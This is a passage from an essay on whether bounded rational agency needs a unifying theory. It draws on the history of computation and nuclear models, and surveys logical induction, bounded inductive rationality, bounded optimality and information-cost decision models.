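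The case is less encouraging for a theory of bounded agents than for a theory of ideal ones. The three definitions are equivalent in what an agent with unlimited time and memory can compute, but the number of steps a computation takes depends more on the model. A Turing machine with one tape needs a number of steps that grows like $n^2$ to check whether a string of $n$ symbols reads the same backwards, while a machine with two tapes needs only about $n$. The usual models can still simulate one another with at most a polynomial slowdown, meaning that the new running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the original. A theory of bounded agents might be robust in this rougher sense, but different versions of it could still rank two practical agents differently.

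### Two models of the atomic nucleus

The liquid-drop model treats a nucleus as a drop of dense fluid that nobody can compress. It gives the binding energy, the energy needed to pull the nucleus apart, as

$$B = k_1 A - k_2 A^{2/3} - k_3\,Z(Z-1)\,A^{-1/3} - k_4\,(N-Z)^2 A^{-1} + k_5\,\delta\,A^{-1/2}$$

Here $Z$ is the number of protons, $N$ the number of neutrons, and $A$ their total. The first term grows with the drop's volume. The second corrects for particles at the surface, which have fewer neighbours, and the third corrects for the electric repulsion between protons. The fourth lowers the energy when protons and neutrons are unequal in number. In the last term, $\delta$ is 1 if both numbers are even, −1 if both are odd and 0 otherwise. Physicists fit the five constants, $k_1$ to $k_5$, to data. *The DNA of nuclear models* (2025) puts the typical error at roughly 3 million electronvolts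 (MeV), or around 0.1% of the total for large nuclei.

The liquid drop model's remaining errors follow a pattern, because it does not explain why nuclei are unusually stable when the number of protons or neutrons is 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 or 126. The shell model of 1949 explains these numbers as full shells. Each particle moves independently through a force field that represents the average effect of all the others, and the particles fill energy levels much as electrons do in an atom. But this assumes that the particles hardly disturb one another, while particles in a dense fluid ought to collide constantly.

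Physicists have partly explained how both models can work. In *The Shell Model as Unified View of Nuclear Structure*, Caurier, Martínez-Pinedo and colleagues credit Keith Brueckner with an important step in 1954. Two protons, or two neutrons, cannot occupy the same quantum state, so most collisions inside a nucleus cannot happen because the particles would have no free state to move into. In the same decade, Aage Bohr, Ben Mottelson and others built a "unified model" in which particles move independently inside a nucleus that can itself stretch and rotate. Even so, for almost twenty years many physicists still kept the shell model for a few especially important nuclei and used the unified model for the rest.

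Later, in *Multiscale physics of atomic nuclei from first principles*, Sun, Ekström and colleagues (2024) calculated both the binding energies and the rotations of neon nuclei from the forces between protons and neutrons. This is hard because the energies differ so much in size. The energy of magnesium-34's lowest rotation is only 0.26% of its binding energy. Calculations of this kind for deformed nuclei had so far covered only light and medium-mass ones. In *Effective field theories for collective excitations of atomic nuclei*, Coello Pérez and Papenbrock (2024) show that some of the old models are the first approximation in a series that physicists can extend step by step, estimating the error each time. They derive the spacing of rotational energy levels from symmetry alone, without a model of the nucleus. But they report that physicists relied on the old models to interpret some of the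 most detailed calculations, and would otherwise have struggled to see the rotations in the results.

The nucleus therefore has a common underlying theory, but physicists still need several models of it. Someone who looked only at the models in use would wrongly conclude that no common theory exists. People could make the same mistake about agency. The cases differ, though, because physicists had quantum mechanics before they had either model, and agency researchers have no agreed equivalent for bounded agents.

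### Levins's trade-off

Levins gave a general reason to expect many models. A faithful model of nature might need 100 equations and hundreds of measurements, some taking a lifetime each, and nobody could make sense of the solution. So biologists simplify, and Levins claimed that they cannot maximise generality, realism and precision at once. Fishery biologists gave up generality to make exact predictions about particular fish. Physicists who moved into biology gave up realism and wrote general equations that left out factors such as time lags. Levins preferred to give up precision and predict only the direction of an effect.

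He concluded that a satisfactory theory is usually "a cluster of models". He called a result robust if several models with different simplifications produce it, and wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". For instance, three quite different models all implied that species in an uncertain environment evolve to use a wider range of conditions. A standard growth equation also implies that faster-breeding species have smaller average populations, but this result is not robust, because adding a term for extra predators can reverse it. Separate models of agency could support robust principles in the same way without merging into one theory.

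Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that the three virtues need not conflict. They called a model more general if it applies to more real systems, and more realistic if it takes account of more of the variables that matter. On these definitions, adding a variable can improve a model in both respects without making it less precise. For example, a population of size $N$ that grows at the rate $rN$ grows without limit. The rate $rN(1 - N/K)$ adds a maximum size $K$ and covers more real populations. It reduces to $rN$ as $K$ becomes very large, which is what the limit test requires of a successor theory.

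In *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, Levins (1993) agreed that biologists can often improve a poor model's generality, realism and precision together. His claim was about the best models available at a given time, where improving one of these normally worsens another. He asked why anyone would ever stop adding terms to a model if doing so always helped. This reply defends a weaker version of the trade-off. A new idea could still produce better models than any now available, and the reply gives no estimate of how severe the trade-off is for models of agency. Levins also said that the conflict is about method and not about nature, so his argument supports using several models whether or not a single theory underlies them.

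### Philosophers on unity and plurality

The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1981 that scientists explain things by unifying them, which means deriving many facts by reusing a few patterns of argument. He required the patterns to be stringent, so that one cannot fit anything into them. By this standard, several unrelated models of agency under one name would not count as a single theory, because each would need its own pattern of argument. Kitcher's account explains why a successor theory would be valuable, but it does not show that one exists.

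In *Scientific Pluralism* (2006), Stephen Kellert, Helen Longino and Kenneth Waters held that some subjects may need several accounts that cannot be combined, and that only investigation can show which subjects these are. They did not claim that a single complete account is impossible. Their position does not support ruling out a successor theory in advance or treating the lack of one as proof that the subject is immature.

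### Is AI safety like a moon landing?

Wyeth also argued that the precedents from science are the wrong ones for AI safety, which he considers an engineering problem. Engineers who want to put a person on the moon deal with the obstacles to that goal one by one. They don't usually follow up whatever puzzles them in the hope of finding a new paradigm. He challenged Ngo to explain why making AI safe is more like inventing relativity than like going to the moon.

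A commenter replied that in an engineering problem people already understand the relevant principles, and only have to decide how much cost to accept for how much safety. In their view, AI safety research has got about as far towards its goal as space travel had with the rocket equation, which Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published in 1903:

$$\Delta v = v_e \ln\frac{m_0}{m_1}$$

A rocket's gain in speed depends on the speed of its exhaust and on the ratio of its mass before and after burning fuel. With exhaust at 3 kilometres a second, a rocket must start about 20 times as heavy as it finishes to gain 9 kilometres a second. The comparison with this equation conveys well that very little of the work has been done, but it is a poor argument for a new paradigm. The equation follows from Newton's laws, and the people who reached the moon 66 years after its publication didn't need to replace those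 laws.

Wyeth answered that engineering problems can include scientific ones, and that he calls this one engineering because the goal is an effect rather than understanding. The commenter accepted this but thought the label was misleading because far more science than engineering was left to do. Another commenter wanted to understand agents as well as nuclear engineers understand power plants. These engineers can predict a plant's output and likely failures, but that level of understanding doesn't always require a unified theory. Physicists ran the first nuclear reactor in 1942, seven years before the shell model, using reaction rates they had measured.

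Benson-Tilsen had a better reason to think that safety depends on a general theory. A sufficiently capable agent may change itself, and engineers who don't understand minds in general can't tell which of its features will survive the change. Wyeth still thought it was a mistake to study what a mind is in order to understand something narrower, such as trust. If Benson-Tilsen is right about self-modification, the moon landing is a bad comparison because rockets don't redesign themselves.

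### What chosen cases can show

These four cases are not a random sample. Ngo picked an example in which anomalies led to a better theory, Wyeth picked one in which much diversity remained, and computation and the nucleus were chosen because they illustrate two outcomes especially well. Famous successes are also easier to remember than abandoned searches for a unifying theory.

A hand-picked example is weak evidence of how often anomalies lead to a single better theory. Suppose that history offers 20 independent cases of a theory with serious anomalies, and that each had a 10% chance of ending with a single better theory. The chance that at least one did is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%. If each had a 50% chance, it is almost 100%. Someone looking for a favourable example would probably find one at either rate, so finding one is very little help in telling which rate is right. A better estimate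 would need a list of theories from many subjects that had known anomalies at some fixed date, say 1900, and a record of what became of each. Neither Ngo nor Wyeth cited anything like this.

Even hand-picked cases can refute general claims. Biology and computation show that unifying theories are not confined to physics, and the case of the nucleus shows that physicists can go on using several models even when a common theory exists. These cases are also a reason not to judge too early. Kleene proved his equivalence within months of Church's proposal, and physicists began to reconcile their models of the nucleus within a few years, but biologists took about three decades after the rediscovery of Mendel's work in 1900 to join genetics to natural selection. For much of that time, many biologists thought the two were rivals.

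## Uncertainty about logic and mathematics

Suppose that a ticket costs $1 and pays $1,000 if a certain 200-digit number, picked at random, is prime. A buyer with only pencil and paper can't work out whether it is. But she may know the prime number theorem, by which roughly one in every $\ln x$ whole numbers near $x$ is prime. For 200-digit numbers, that is about 1 in 460. At those odds the ticket is worth about $2.17 on average, so she should buy it. If she sees that the last digit is 1, 3, 7 or 9, her estimate of the chance rises to about 1 in 184, because no large prime ends in any other digit. If she then divides the number by each of the 25 primes below 100 and always gets a remainder, it rises to about 1 in 55.

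EU maximisation rules out all of these estimates because it assumes logical omniscience. By the laws of probability, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Any statement implies every mathematical truth. So if the number is prime, "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, and a coherent agent must be as sure that the number is prime as that 1 + 1 = 2. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) makes this point with a digit of π. If the number is not prime, the same reasoning gives a probability of 0 that it is. The ticket is then worth either $1,000 or nothing, and the only advice that follows from the theory is to find out whether the number is prime.

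The usual defence of the probability laws is the Dutch book argument that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. But a bookmaker who has found a factor of the number can sell the buyer ticket after ticket at $2 and never pay out. The philosopher Ellery Eells objected in 1990 that the bookmaker needs only one logical fact that the buyer lacks. Her losses show that she knew less than he did, not that she was irrational.

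The right estimate also depends on what the reasoner can compute. A laptop can test in a fraction of a second whether a 200-digit number is prime, without finding any factors, so 1 in 460 is a poor estimate for anyone with a laptop. Researchers use very remote digits of π as examples that are hard for computers too, as Savage did in 1967 when discussing this weakness in the theory of personal probability. Nobody knows a quick way to guess such digits better than chance, so 10% seems right for the claim that one of them is a 7.

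### Hacking and Garber

In the same year the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed replacing logical possibility with personal possibility. Something counts as possible for a person until she has worked out that it isn't, and she only has to respect the implications she knows about. The ticket buyer may then hold a probability between 0 and 1 until she finishes the calculation.

Daniel Garber's 1983 repair addressed a puzzle about how evidence that is already known can support a new theory. Astronomers had known for over fifty years that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory implies, and physicists counted this in favour of general relativity once Einstein derived it in 1915. A perfect Bayesian couldn't count it, because evidence that is already certain can't raise the probability of anything. Garber argued that the physicists had learned a logical fact, that relativity implies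 the orbit. He let his agent treat "this theory implies that evidence" as a simple sentence with no inner structure, so that the agent could be unsure of it and later learn it.

Both repairs permit uncertainty about logic, but neither determines how much is reasonable. A person can satisfy Hacking's rules whether they give the 200-digit number a 90% chance of being prime or a 1 in 460 chance. Garrabrant and colleagues set out to address this by working out how to assign probabilities before anyone has a proof.

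### A market in sentences

Their proposal, logical induction, weakens the Dutch book argument by considering only bookmakers with limited computing power. Benson-Tilsen, one of the proposers, argued against Wyeth in the 2026 exchange that researchers still lack fundamental concepts for understanding agency. The set-up has these parts.

- Theorems: a slow process adds proved statements to a list day by day. On day $n$, for instance, the list could hold every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most $n$ characters.
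- Prices: each day the reasoner gives every sentence a price between $0 and $1. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, so a price of 75 cents stands for a probability of 75%.
- Traders: a trader is a program that takes in the prices so far and outputs an order to buy or sell shares. It has to run in polynomial time, which means that its running time on day $n$ grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$.

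Some sentences will never be proved or refuted, so the definition needs a way to value shares in them. It uses every assignment of "true" and "false" to the sentences that obeys the basic rules for "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems listed so far. Each such assignment gives a trader's holdings a value. A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days and the assignments still allowed on each day, have a lower limit but no upper limit. A sequence of prices is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

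Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, even though a proof appears on day 10. A trader that buys one share a day never has more than $5 at risk, and from day 10 it gains 50 cents a day without end, so such prices violate the criterion. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody can prove or refute. If "A or B" is a theorem but neither A nor B is, and their prices stay at 20 and 30 cents, then one share of each costs 50 cents in total, and the pair is worth at least $1 in every assignment still allowed.

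The algorithm for setting the prices rests on two ideas. The first is that for any single trader there are prices at which it gains nothing. If the trader buys a sentence when its price is low and sells when it is high, at some price in between it does neither. If it buys at every price, the algorithm sets the price at $1, and the trader can't gain because no share pays more than that. This works only if the size of the trader's order changes continuously with the prices. For example, a trader could bet on the sentence "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents". If it switched from buying to selling at exactly 50 cents, it would profit at every price, but if its orders change continuously, there must be a price at which it does nothing.

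The second idea is to combine all polynomial-time traders into one large trader. The algorithm goes through a list of them, including more each day, and merges their orders, with a cap on what each can lose. If the large trader can't gain without limit, neither can any trader within it.

### What follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 requirements that earlier writers had placed on good reasoning about logic. They designed their algorithm to meet only two: that a computer can calculate the probabilities, and that nobody can exploit them in practice. Ten of the others turned out to follow from these two. Most of the proofs show that if the probabilities lacked one of these properties, a trader who bet at those prices could exploit them.

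Convergence is the simplest case. If the price of a sentence kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy low, sell high and gain at least 20 cents each time, while never risking more than the price of one share. So the probability of every sentence converges to a limit. These limits are coherent, meaning that theorems get a probability of 1, contradictions get 0, and sentences that nobody can prove or refute get probabilities that obey the usual laws.

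An algorithm that just waited for proofs could also eventually give every theorem a probability of 1. Logical inductors do better because they can assign high probabilities to theorems before finding proofs. Suppose a fast program outputs one true statement a day, and the proofs of these statements quickly become astronomically long. An inductor's probability for the $n$th statement on day $n$ still tends to 1 as $n$ grows. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy learned to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's conjectures before he could prove them.

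When no polynomial-time method can find a pattern in which sentences are true, an inductor's probabilities for them approach the overall frequency of true sentences. For example, its probability that a remote digit of π is 7 approaches 10%, provided that the digits are as hard to predict as they seem. This theorem is the closest to the ticket buyer's reasoning, but an inductor would not stay at 1 in 460 for primes, because a trader could run a fast primality test and profit.

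Inductors are also calibrated, in the sense that if the proportion of true sentences among those given about 80% converges, it converges to 80%. The proportion may not converge. Suppose that sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and that one unpredictable digit decides whether a whole block is true or false. The best probability for each sentence is 50%, but near the end of a long true block, almost all the sentences given 50% so far have been true.

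A further theorem, on self-trust, shows roughly that an inductor gives a sentence a probability of at least 80% on the assumption that its own future probability for that sentence will be above 80%. Gödel's work ruled out strong forms of self-trust for systems that accept only proofs. An inductor for arithmetic also comes to expect that there is no proof of a contradiction below a given length, which can grow as fast as any computable function of the day. But its probability for the full claim that arithmetic is consistent stays below 1 even in the limit, because the axioms of arithmetic do not prove it.

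The last major result connects logic with experience. The standard ideal for predicting observations is Ray Solomonoff's universal prior, which weights programs by their length as AIXI does. To compare the two, one adds new symbols to the language that the axioms do not mention, and reads them as a stream of observations that can each be 0 or 1. Then for every finite string of observations $\sigma$,

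$$\mathbb{P}_\infty(\sigma) > C \cdot M(\sigma)$$

where $\mathbb{P}_\infty$ is the inductor's limiting probability, $M$ is Solomonoff's prior and $C$ is a positive constant that is the same for every string. In other words, if one scores predictions by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, the inductor's limit never falls behind by more than a fixed total. No constant works in the opposite direction. The inductor gives a positive probability to the set of all consistent ways of settling every question in arithmetic, and Solomonoff's prior gives this set none. The comparison is only with the limit, however, and a program can approach the limit but never finish computing it.

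### The price of the repair

Almost all of these theorems are about what happens eventually. Replacing every price on day 23 with zero leaves the sequence a logical inductor, as does changing the prices on any finite number of days. A reasoner could therefore have absurd beliefs about mathematics for a whole human lifetime and still satisfy the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account impractical and admit that the algorithm wastes resources and that their bounds on how fast it converges are poor. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory sets no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and gives no useful estimate of how much computation a task will take.

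Logical induction also cannot meet some of the 17 requirements. One is that belief in a general law should approach certainty as the reasoner works through all its instances. No algorithm can do this and also be coherent in the limit. It is also unclear whether logical induction solves Garber's puzzle about old evidence. Logical induction is not a method for making decisions, even about which sentences to work on next.

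### From belief to choice

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, report that putting an inductor's probabilities into the expected utility formula fails as a way to make decisions, because the agent needs sensible beliefs about what would happen if it took an option that it will not take. Randomising would avoid the problem, but they don't think a theory of rationality should require it. They start instead from choice, with an agent that faces an endless series of decisions, each with a reward between 0 and 1, and learns only the reward of the option it took.

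In this theory, a hypothesis is a program that outputs a recommended option and a promised reward for each decision. The agent outputs a choice and an estimate of that choice's reward. It counts as rational if it meets two conditions.

- Its estimates do not exceed its rewards on average in the long run.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent has good grounds for rejecting it. It must have followed the hypothesis's recommendations often enough that the total shortfall between promises and rewards grows without limit.

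An agent can meet both conditions by holding an auction for each decision. Each hypothesis has an account and bids its promised reward or its whole balance, whichever is smaller. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward. A hypothesis that promises 0.9 and brings in 0.5 loses 0.4 each time it wins, so its balance is soon too low to win. Every hypothesis also receives a small regular allowance, so none is excluded for good.

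Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between a certain payment of 0.6 and a payment equal to the $10^{100}$th binary digit of π. A Bayesian is supposed to compute the digit, which is probably impossible in practice. Given a long series of such choices with different certain payments, their agent learns to bet on the digit when the certain payment is below 0.5 and to take the payment when it is above. More generally, if the options are lotteries whose expected rewards are quick to compute, the agent's average reward ends up at least as high as an EU maximiser's. The agent needs more computing time than the hypotheses it evaluates, but only by a factor that can grow arbitrarily slowly.

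Performance in the early rounds depends on the allowance rule. Their example of a rule that works gives hypothesis number $i$ an allowance of $1/(n\,i^2)$ in round $n$. The average overestimate after 1,000 rounds is then at most about 0.012, but the tenth hypothesis on the list, if it has won no auctions, must wait about $10^{43}$ rounds before it can bid 1. Replacing $n$ with $\sqrt{n}$ also satisfies the conditions of the proof. This cuts the wait to about 2,600 rounds but raises the limit on the average overestimate after 1,000 rounds to about 0.1. The main theorems hold for both rules, so they can't be used to choose between them.

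### Does the repair change what belief is?

Demski thinks it does. In a 2020 essay he adopted the name "radical probabilism" from Richard Jeffrey, who had rejected the idea that all learning starts from certainties. In the standard Bayesian account, an agent changes its beliefs by becoming certain of new evidence and then applying Bayes' rule. A logical inductor's probabilities can also change because it has had more time to compute. The ticket buyer's probability changed in this way when she moved from 1 in 184 to 1 in 55, since the remainders she found followed from what she already knew. Demski concluded that a rational change of belief need not be an application of Bayes' rule.

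A weaker rule still holds, which is that agents should not be able to predict which way their own beliefs will move. Anyone who expects to be more confident tomorrow has a reason to be more confident today. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a version of this for logical inductors. They also prove that conditioning an inductor on a new axiom, using the usual formula for conditional probability, produces an inductor for the enlarged set of axioms. Bayes' rule therefore remains valid as one way of learning among several. If Demski is right, this looks more like a successor theory than a patch, since the old account of learning becomes a special case of a wider one.

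Wyeth gives logical induction a smaller role. In *We are confused about agency*, he lists it among the reasonably good existing concepts for discussing self-improving agents, but adds that such theoretical systems tend to be impractical compared with cruder machine learning. He sees it as one bounded approximation to Solomonoff's method, with extra guarantees about consistency and self-trust, and isn't sure that anyone needs it to understand real intelligent systems. Engineers train today's systems through many small adjustments to continuous quantities, and he finds it hard to see how to adapt logical induction to this. He leans towards leaving logic to an agent that decides for itself how to manipulate symbols in a mental workspace.

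His practical doubt is strong, and the theorems do not resolve it. But "approximation to Solomonoff's method" is too modest a description, because the limit that an inductor approaches is strictly better than Solomonoff's prior in the sense defined above. Giving Solomonoff's prior the axioms one after another does not produce a good reasoner about arithmetic either. The probability it assigns to the first $n$ axioms together shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, and its conditional probabilities can then go wrong.

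### Applying the five tests

The two theories partly pass the limit test. With unlimited time, a logical inductor's beliefs obey the ordinary laws of probability. Oesterheld and colleagues recover EU maximisation for lotteries with known odds, but their agent tries to get the highest reward from each choice and ignores the effect on later ones. An EU maximiser such as AIXI plans ahead.

Logical inductors are more robust than AIXI, at least in the long run. The theorems about them hold whichever universal computer one uses to measure complexity. Polynomial time isn't essential either, since a stricter limit on the traders gives a less capable inductor that runs faster. But over any finite period, which is all a real agent has, almost everything depends on arbitrary choices, as the two allowance rules show.

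The agreement test has no result yet. Oesterheld and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that one could build their agents from logical inductors that make random or random-looking choices. They also ask whether a modified version of their criterion would imply coherent beliefs. A proof of either would be weaker evidence than the agreement between Turing and Church, because logical induction partly inspired the theory of choice.

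Neither theory does well on prediction. Any finite record of beliefs is compatible with the logical induction criterion, so no observation of a real reasoner could count against it. According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a successful theory of bounded rationality would let researchers skip every machine learning experiment whose result it already predicted.

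The shared-repair test gives its most encouraging result for the successor view. Unsurprisingly, a method for logical uncertainty also handles uncertain observations, but the theory of choice also handles problems where the payoffs depend on the agent's own choice. Suppose that one option pays 0.5, and the other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 if it doesn't. A logically omniscient agent that always takes the best option can't exist here. If it knew that it would take the first option, the second would be worth 1, so it would take the second instead. If it knew that it would take the second, that option would be worth 0, so it would take the first. The kind of agent that Oesterheld and colleagues describe learns to take the 0.5, without any new assumption. A supporter of separate models can reply that the two anomalies are closely related, since Oesterheld and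 colleagues trace both to logical omniscience.

The repair does not account for the time and effort that thinking takes. Savage had asked in 1967 for a version of probability theory that did. The ticket buyer has to decide whether a $1 ticket is worth another hour of division, and she cannot use either theory to do so.

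## Deciding when thinking takes time

Suppose an agent can choose between an option worth 10 and one that is equally likely to be worth 14 or 4. A calculation would reveal which. Without the calculation, the uncertain option is worth 9 on average, so the agent should take the 10. With it, the agent gets 14 half the time and takes the 10 otherwise, for an average of 12. If calculating reduces the payoff by 1, the agent gets 11 on average and should calculate. If it reduces the payoff by 3, the agent gets 9 on average and should take the 10 straight away.

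In general, a calculation is worth the average value of what the agent would choose after it, minus the value of what the agent would choose now. The ticket buyer with her 200-digit number can use the same rule. After dividing by the primes below 100, she puts the chance that it is prime at 1 in 55, so the ticket is worth about $18 and she will buy it for $1 even without calculating further. A definite answer would only save her that dollar in the 54 cases out of 55 where the number is not prime, so she should spend no more than 98 cents' worth of effort on finding out.

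Real agents constantly have to choose whether to keep calculating or act, because calculating takes time. Standard EU maximisation provides no guidance on this choice, which would not arise for an agent that lost nothing by calculating.

### Thinking about thinking

Computer scientists use the word metareasoning for reasoning about which calculations to do, and this also takes time. In the example, the agent had to work out that the calculation would add 2. If working this out reduces its total by 0.5 and the calculation reduces it by 1, the agent ends up with 10.5, which is still more than 10. If working it out reduces the total by 1.5 instead, the agent ends up with 9.5 and would have done better not to consider calculating. But to know that, it would have had to reason about whether to consider calculating, which also takes time, and so on without end.

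The statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1971 that a rational agent should maximise expected utility after subtracting the utility it loses by deliberating. He applied this to chess programs, which can't examine every line of play. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), take the proposal to mean that an ideal program with a time limit for each move would examine exactly those positions that lead it to the best move it can find in time. Identifying those positions may be much harder than choosing a move. Ortega and Braun, in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (2012), call this a paradox, because an agent with limited resources would have to solve a harder problem than an agent without limits.

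The economist Barton Lipman addressed the regress in his 1991 paper *How to Decide How to Decide How to…*. His agent is unsure which option is best, which procedure for finding out is best, which procedure for choosing a procedure is best, and so on. Lipman gave conditions under which this series of problems has a fixed point, where adding another level changes nothing. A modeller can then treat the agent as choosing optimally, given its own view of the problem, so the regress doesn't make optimal deliberation contradictory. But an agent in the middle of a decision can't work through infinitely many levels to reach the fixed point, so the result is more useful for describing the agent than for helping it decide.

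### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian stop the regress by ranking programs instead of decisions. Take a machine $M$, the set $\mathcal{L}_M$ of all programs that it can run, and a range of environments $\mathbf{E}$ with a probability for each. Let $V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$ be the average utility of what happens when $M$ runs program $l$ in these environments. A bounded-optimal agent runs

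$$l_{\text{opt}} = \underset{l\,\in\,\mathcal{L}_M}{\arg\max}\; V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

Time that a program spends on metareasoning lowers its score in the same way as any other delay, so deciding when to think needs no separate theory. The designer, not the agent, has to find the best program. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any one of about $2^{67{,}000{,}000}$ different programs. Some of them play legal chess, and at least one of those must have the best average score against grandmasters under tournament rules, though Russell and Subramanian admit that they don't know which.

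They can identify the best program in simpler cases. Suppose a machine has three procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the deadline is in 8 seconds, it should run the slowest. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds, the slowest procedure has only a 30% chance of finishing in time, so it is worth 0.21 on average. Running the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one is worth 0.25 on average, and no other sequence does better. Russell and Subramanian apply this kind of analysis to a mail-sorting machine that reads postcodes and must route each letter before the next arrives.

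Which program is best depends on the range of environments it will face. Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, describe a game in which a player receives a large odd number and says whether it is prime. A right answer pays 2, a wrong one loses 1,000, and declining to answer pays 1. If testing the number takes too much computation, the best program for numbers in general declines to answer. But for any one number, the best program outputs the right answer without calculating, because someone could have written that answer into it. Bounded optimality is therefore informative only about an agent that will meet many situations its designer can't list in advance, and someone has to choose the probabilities of those situations.

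The best program also changes with the machine, and a program written for one computer may not run on another. Russell and Subramanian therefore propose a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if, on a machine some fixed number of times faster, it does at least as well as any program does on the original machine, once the environments are complex enough. They show how to build one program that meets this standard for many kinds of time pressure. It runs the best program for a 1-second deadline, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, then 8 and so on. In the three-procedure example, a machine four times as fast is enough, because running the earlier programs takes up to half the time and the doubling steps can overshoot the real deadline by up to another factor of two.

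### Bounded optimality as psychology

In 2020 the cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths turned this idea into a method for studying people, called resource-rational analysis. A researcher first describes the problem that a mental ability solves, then lists the procedures a brain could plausibly use and the time and effort each takes. The researcher works out which procedure best balances solving the problem well against saving time and effort, compares its behaviour with people's, and revises the assumptions where the two differ.

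Lieder and Griffiths have applied the method to anchoring, people's tendency to give estimates too close to the number they started from. In their model, a person starts from a guess and adjusts it repeatedly. Each adjustment takes about as long as the last but removes less error. Eventually another adjustment isn't worth the time, so the best procedure stops early and leaves a bias towards the starting point. A bias that looks like a mistake by the standard of EU maximisation may therefore result from a sensible use of time.

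Researchers can also explain almost anything this way if they can freely choose the procedures and the penalties for using them. Halpern and Pass acknowledge the same problem in their own framework. They can make any strategies that a computer can carry out the best ones by setting a large enough penalty for using others. They reply that people do keep to inferior strategies because switching takes effort. This is reasonable, but it helps only if researchers measure the effort separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

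### Putting a price on information

Ortega and Braun start from the probabilities $p_0(x)$ with which an agent would choose each option $x$ if it didn't think at all. They penalise the agent for moving away from these probabilities, which avoids the need to list procedures. They assume that the penalty for narrowing down a set of possibilities depends only on the probability of what is left, is higher when that probability is lower, and adds up over successive steps. It follows that the penalty is proportional to the negative logarithm of the probability. Going from eight equally likely options to one, for instance, carries three times the penalty of going from two to one, because it takes three halvings. The same formula gives the work needed to push a gas molecule into a small part of its box.

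The agent then chooses the probabilities $p(x)$ that maximise

$$\sum_x p(x)\left[\,U(x) - \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)}\right]$$

The average of $U(x)$ over the options is the expected utility, and the term subtracted from it is the penalty for thinking, which carries less weight as $\beta$ rises. The solution is to choose each option with a probability proportional to $p_0(x)\,e^{\beta U(x)}$. With two options of utility 1 and 0 and equal starting probabilities, the agent picks the better one 73% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 99.3% of the time at $\beta = 5$. If the agent's habit is to pick the worse option nine times out of ten, these figures fall to 23% and 94%. At $\beta = 0$ the agent follows its habits, and as $\beta$ grows without limit, the probability that it picks the best option approaches 1.

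Solving this equation would itself take thought, so the regress seems to return. Ortega and Braun reply that the agent never solves it. It searches at random until its resources run out, and only an outside observer describes the result as a trade-off. They compare the agent to someone who draws numbered balls from an urn, puts each one back, and records the highest number so far. In one of their examples, the numbers run from 1 to 10, high ones are rare, and each draw subtracts 0.02 from the payoff. Further draws add less and less, and it is best to stop after about 35.

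They also prove that if $\beta$ equals the number of draws, the gap between their formula and the result of such a search shrinks exponentially as the number of draws rises. This is less impressive than it sounds, because with many draws both pick the best option almost every time. The match is rough when there are few draws. With two equally likely options, a single draw finds the better one 50% of the time, while the formula gives 73%.

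A more serious problem is that information and computation are different things. Halpern and Pass imagine a secret worth $1 million in a safe that opens with a combination of 40 binary digits. Someone offers to reveal the first 20. These digits contain no information about the secret, so the usual formula for the value of information gives them a value of zero. But they reduce the number of combinations left to try from about a trillion to about a million. A measure based on the logarithm of probability falls only from 40 units to 20, while the time needed falls by a factor of a million. Ortega and Braun left for later work the question of how their measure relates to the time and memory that algorithms use.

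### Do the three repairs agree?

In bounded optimality, resource-rational analysis and Ortega and Braun's theory, the agent maximises utility minus the cost of obtaining it. Resource-rational analysis is bounded optimality applied to brains, so it is unsurprising that those two agree. If resource-rational analysis also adopts Ortega and Braun's cost, it yields their choice formula. Game theorists were already using a version of that formula with equal starting probabilities, called quantal response equilibrium. *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs* (2021) uses the same cost in a model of markets.

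The repairs can still give different answers to the same problem. Take two options worth 1 and 0, and a machine that needs 3 seconds to work out which is which. With a 4-second deadline, a bounded-optimal program picks the better option every time. With a 2-second deadline, it can only guess and is right half the time. Under Ortega and Braun's formula, accuracy varies smoothly between these extremes, and at $\beta = 1$ the agent is right 73% of the time regardless of what makes the problem hard. A modeller could reproduce that figure by averaging over problems of different difficulty, but the formula doesn't determine which average to take.

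This is much weaker than the agreement between Turing and Church, who could translate any program in one system into the other. Converting seconds on a given machine into units of information requires further assumptions about how the agent searches. By Kitcher's standard, "maximise utility minus cost" unifies very little until someone specifies the cost, because otherwise the formula can fit any behaviour.

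### Does computer science rule out an elegant theory?

Wyeth said that intuitions from theoretical computer science made him doubt that bounded rationality has an elegant complete theory, though *We are confused about agency* doesn't say which results he meant. The strongest candidate is a theorem Manuel Blum published in 1967, which shows that some functions have no fastest program. For any program that computes such a function, another is faster on all but finitely many inputs. Where the first program needs $2^{1000}$ steps, the second may need at most 1,000. A third program improves on the second in the same way, and so on forever.

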